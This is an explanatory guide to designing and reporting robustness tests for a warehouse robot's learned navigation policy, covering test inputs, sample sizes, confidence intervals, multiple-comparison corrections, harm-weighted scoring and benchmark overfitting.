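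| Shelf and floor colours | three schemes | five new schemes |
| Camera angle | level | up to 5 degrees down |
| Camera fault (outer zone) | never | black for up to two seconds |
| Outdoor scenes | never | excluded, because the robot can't leave the building |

### Twelve inputs and two rejects

The company can send someone to rescue the robot on at most one in five unusual trips, so four of the tests require a success rate above 0.80. A success rate passes only if its whole 95 per cent interval is above the required rate.

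| Input | Question | Expected response | Control | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layouts, otherwise as in training | Can it do its ordinary job? | Stop at the panel | Best constant policy | Success above 0.85 |
| 50 random actions before it takes over | Can it recover from unusual places? | Stop at the panel | Scripted driver succeeds from there | Success above 0.80 |
| Panel halfway along an aisle | Does it seek the panel or the end? | Stop at the panel | Same layout, panel at the end | Success above 0.80 |
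| Orange and blue panels in one aisle | Does it seek orange or any panel? | Stop at orange | Swap the two panels | Success above 0.80 |
| No panel | Does it notice that the task is impossible? | Call for help | Same layout with a panel | Calls above 0.90 |
| Pallet sticking out | Does it avoid obstacles? | Go round or call | Scripted driver gets past | No collision in 300 trips |
| Half brightness | Can it work at dusk? | Stop at the panel | People can find the panel | Success falls by less than 0.05 |
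| New shelf and floor colours | Does decoration matter? | Stop at the panel | Same actions give the same states | Success falls by less than 0.05 |
| Camera tilted 5 degrees down | Does a knocked camera matter? | Stop at the panel | Panel stays in view | Success above 0.80 |
| Grey frames and static | What does it do by default? | None | Repeat each frame | None, report the action |
| Camera black for two seconds | Is it safe during a fault? | Stop or creep | Same trip, camera working | No collision in 300 trips |
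| Photographs with a forklift edited in | Does it react to something the simulator lacks? | Anything but forward | Unedited photographs, checked by two people | Forward on under 5% |

The scripted driver, which knows the map, shows that a layout is solvable, but it must react to the robot's actual position instead of replaying fixed commands. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies, trained largely by imitation, with faults such as a moved camera or a wrong control rate. The first check of the control-rate fault blindly replayed recorded commands, which made even mild conditions look impossible. A scripted controller that re-read the arm's position at every step showed that at least 14 of the 20 conditions were solvable.

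The tester rejects two other candidates. The first fills the frame with a photograph of a forest. If the robot stops, it may be acting prudently or just following its default action. If it drives on, it hasn't failed to detect a shelf, because the photograph contains none. Neither result would change what the company does, since no forest can appear in front of this camera and the grey and static frames already show the default action.

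The other rejected input tilts the camera 25 degrees down. The camera is 0.5 metres above the floor, and its view extends 20 degrees above and below its centre line. After the tilt, the top of the picture points 5 degrees below horizontal, so nothing higher than 0.5 metres is ever visible. The panel hangs at 0.7 metres, so no policy could find it. At a tilt of 5 degrees, the panel stays in view until the robot is about 0.75 metres away, which is inside the target zone. The steeper tilt could go back into the test set as a camera fault, with calling for help as the expected response.

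### How many episodes?

If an agent succeeds with probability p, its success rate over n independent episodes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 128 episodes and p = 0.5, this is √(0.25/128) ≈ 0.044, so the 95 per cent interval extends about 0.09 either way. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, reports that the interval extends about 0.30 either way with ten episodes, and recommends at least 100 episodes for a claim about a single task.

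The standard error formula fails for success rates near 0 or 1. A robot that succeeds in 20 trips out of 20 would have a standard error of zero, as if its success were certain. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends Wilson or exact intervals in such cases. The 95 per cent Wilson interval here runs from 0.84 to 1. If the robot completes 300 trips without a collision, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true collision rate is below 1 per cent.

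To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, the number of episodes needed in each condition is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 allows a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.80, n is about 199. Telling 0.7 from 0.6 takes about 356, because results vary more near the middle of the scale.

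Testing both conditions in the same layouts takes fewer episodes, because differences in difficulty between layouts then affect both conditions equally. Suppose dim light turns success into failure in 12 per cent of layouts and failure into success in 2 per cent. The success rate still falls by 0.10, but about 108 layouts, each run once per condition, are enough to detect the fall.

Real trips are expensive, and Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most robot studies run only 20 to 40 real trials. Their method adds simulated trials and corrects the result using a smaller number of matched real trials. Suppose the warehouse robot succeeds on 84 per cent of 2,000 simulated trips. On 60 trips run both ways, it succeeds on 85 per cent in simulation and 75 per cent in reality. The corrected estimate is 0.84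 + (0.75 − 0.85) = 0.74. In their experiments with imitation-trained arms, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent when the correlation between simulated and real scores was about 0.6 to 0.7. It gave no reduction in one set of trials where the correlation was near zero.

### Episodes, layouts and training runs

Each of the 199 episodes should use a different layout. Running ten episodes in each of 20 layouts would give a similar total, but a robot that fails once in a layout will probably fail there again. If outcomes within a layout have a correlation of 0.3, those 200 episodes provide only as much information as about 200/(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54 independent ones.

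Cui and colleagues compared two ways of analyzing 168,000 episodes. Treating each episode as independent gave an interval of 0.765 to 0.769 for the average success rate, while treating each task as one unit gave 0.742 to 0.789, which is about twelve times wider. If the warehouse robot makes several deliveries without a reset, those deliveries are also dependent, because each starts where the previous one ended. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, warns that the whole run must then be treated as one unit unless the analysis accounts for this dependence.

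The company can judge one trained robot by testing it on many layouts, but it may also want to know whether a training method, such as randomly colouring the shelves, tends to produce good robots. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to one rat and an algorithm to a subspecies. Testing one rat a thousand times reveals little about how much rats differ, and the same is true of robots trained with the same method.

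Suppose three training runs produce robots that succeed on 85, 90 and 95 per cent of 1,000 trips each. Pooling the 3,000 trips gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.91 for the success rate. Treating each run as one observation gives a standard deviation of 0.05 and an interval of 0.90 ± 4.30 × 0.05/√3, or about 0.78 to 1. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. More trips per robot would hardly narrow this second interval.

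*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the reinforcement learning of language models, also measured a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 99.

Agreement between a few runs can mislead too. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, about 5 per cent of DQN runs failed badly, so ten runs would include no such failure about 60 per cent of the time. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports two tasks where three runs happened to give closely matching results that were contradicted by the results of the next 17.

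It helps to find out where the variation comes from before adding more training runs, test maps or trips. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates differences between training runs, differences between test maps and randomness in the evaluation. More trips in the same layout reduce only the effect of randomness in the evaluation.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Six of the twelve tests compare success in changed and ordinary conditions. If none of the changes had any effect and each comparison had a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent.

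The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.05/6 ≈ 0.0083. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 now requires about 307 layouts per condition instead of 199. Holm's method, which Cui and colleagues used, gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. If the smallest p-value passed and the second smallest were 0.009, the second would pass under Holm but fail under Bonferroni.

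Another option is to name one main comparison beforehand and treat the rest as exploratory. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) did this in a robot policy experiment, and also chose the task as the unit of analysis before the run.

The decision to release the robot is different, because the robot must pass every test. If each test has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a robot that falls short of its mark, the whole set also has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing such a robot, so no correction is needed. However, requiring the robot to pass every test also makes good robots more likely to fail. If the results were independent, a robot with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of the 11 tests with a mark would pass them all only about 57 per cent of the time. Using more layouts reduces this problem, but relaxing the marks after seeing the results would defeat their purpose.

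### Reading the results

In 300 new layouts, the robot succeeds 270 times. The interval for its success rate is 0.86 to 0.93, which passes. With the panel halfway along the aisle, it succeeds only 96 of 300 times. In 180 of the 204 failures, it drives past the panel and stops neatly at the last shelf. This is goal misgeneralisation, so the company needs to add layouts with the panel elsewhere.

At half brightness, 24 layouts change from success to failure and 9 change from failure to success. The success rate falls by 0.05, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.09. Dim light probably does some harm, but the true fall might be smaller or larger than the limit of 0.05. The robot has not passed, though testing more layouts might show whether the fall is within the limit.

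Recording more than whether each trial succeeded takes little extra effort. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) compared two imitation-trained policies that put an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the other in 14. When the first policy failed, it was mostly because it didn't hold the bar, while the second picked the bar up every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place. A company might well prefer one of these faults to the other.

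### Single frames need whole trips beside them

In the forklift test, the robot sees 200 edited photographs, each repeated four times as if the robot had just stopped. It chooses to drive forward on three of them, or 1.5 per cent, so it passes.

That result doesn't show that the robot is safe around forklifts. If approaching one takes ten decisions and the errors are independent, the robot drives forward at least once on 14 per cent of approaches. Whether that causes a collision depends on how close the robot is. Testing on single photographs can also make stopping look better than it is, because on a trip the next frames will be nearly the same, so the robot may stop again and again without ever calling for help.

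Some faults are invisible in a single frame. In one of Cui and colleagues' tests, the arm carried out every command in a slightly rotated direction. The first camera image matched the normal one pixel for pixel, but at the largest rotation the average success rate fell from 0.932 to 0.279.

### Why one score misleads

The simplest summary is the average over all the tests, but that average depends on which tests the tester chose. Cui and colleagues' benchmark has eleven kinds of change, three of which affect the fixed camera that views the scene. The model X-VLA is nearly unaffected by the rotated commands but performs poorly when the camera is moved. It averages 0.710 over all eleven kinds of change, sixth of the eight models tested on all the tasks. Without the three camera changes, it averages 0.816, which would put it second, so the overall ranking is misleading for someone whose camera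 is bolted down.

The weights should come from the robot's intended use. If condition i occurs on a share fᵢ of trips, the robot fails in that condition with probability qᵢ, and a failure causes harm hᵢ, then the expected harm per trip is Σᵢ fᵢqᵢhᵢ. The worst-case score is the largest value of qᵢhᵢ. Yu and colleagues note that some image benchmarks score the average and others the worst group, and that both situations are common in practice.

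Here are two versions of the warehouse robot, with the cost of a late delivery set at 1.

| Condition | Share of trips | Cost of a failure | Robot A fails | Robot B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aisle | 90% | 1 | 5% | 12% |
| Dusk | 9% | 1 | 10% | 15% |
| Pallet sticking out | 1% | 20 | 20% | 6% |
| **Expected harm per trip** | | | **0.094** | **0.134** |
| **Worst case, harm per trip** | | | **4.0** | **1.2** |

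Robot A performs better than Robot B on average but worse in the worst case. It loses its average lead if knocking over a pallet is more than about 48 times as bad as a late delivery, or if pallets stick out on more than about 2.4 per cent of trips instead of the assumed 1 per cent. The company can only guess at both quantities, so it should publish the values at which the ranking changes.

Expected harm is a reasonable guide for damage to goods, but the company should set a separate limit for injuries, so that no number of punctual deliveries can offset them. A worst-case score is also sensible when the frequencies are unknown or when someone could deliberately cause the bad condition.

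However, the worst of many results is partly due to bad luck, so the tester should rerun the worst condition in new layouts before reporting its score.

### What the report must contain

Published work often omits the basics. In a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 gave the number of trials behind a success rate. Of the 98 that stated a criterion for success, no two used the same one. A reader of the warehouse report needs:

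1. The claim and the dated domain page, with the excluded conditions and rejected candidates and the reason for each.
2. What the robot trained on, including any change that also appears in the test, and how the company chose this version of it.
3. The expected response and pass mark for each input, with the date on which the tester fixed them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who writes the success criteria should not be the one who judges the trips.
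4. Counts as well as percentages, with the number of layouts, trips per layout and training runs. The result for each layout should be available too, because an average doesn't show whether two robots failed in the same places.
5. The interval for each result, the unit behind it, the number of comparisons and the correction.
6. The results of the controls and the validity checks.
7. What the robot did when it failed, with examples.
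8. The result for each condition separately, then the weights and any combined score.
9. The seeds and settings for repeating each trip. With a real robot, photographs of the starting positions serve the same purpose. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting positions. After someone reorganised the lab, it failed all eight attempts from the same positions, so something else in the room had changed.

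### How a test set loses its value

Publishing the inputs lets others check the work, but developers can then train on them. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warned that methods could overfit the 60 or so Atari games in the standard collection, and recommended tuning on some games and testing on others. The games were also fully deterministic, so an agent could score highly by memorising a sequence of actions.

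Drawing new test cases from the same generator doesn't necessarily help. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) redrew the starting positions in LIBERO, and three policies' success rates changed by less than a percentage point. Another benchmark, CALVIN, varies the blocks' positions in training but fixes them in its official test. When the researchers varied the test positions over the training range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14. In effect, the policies had adapted to the test's narrow conditions.

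They also trained small policies on demonstrations recorded under conditions very close to those of a third test, SimplerEnv. These policies completed 91 of 96 attempts, while a model about 40 times larger, with broad earlier training, completed 92. It was impossible to tell from the scores alone which of them had generalised. Developers now use LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, both with and without training on its altered scenes. Every report should give separate results for these two settings, as *Libra-VLA* (2026) does.

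Training an agent on the changes used in a test can still make it better, but often only at handling those changes. Cui and colleagues compared a model with a version trained further on the changes in LIBERO-Plus, which include moving and turning the scene camera. The further-trained version succeeded more often when they made those camera changes. It did no better when they twisted the wrist camera, which was not part of its extra training.

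If the company retrains its robot with panels halfway along the aisles, the tester needs a new input that separates the panel from its usual surroundings, such as an orange panel on a shelf outside any aisle. It makes sense to keep a few such inputs hidden from the developers from the start, use each one rarely, and record every use. Once the developers have seen which hidden inputs the robot fails, the tester should replace those inputs.
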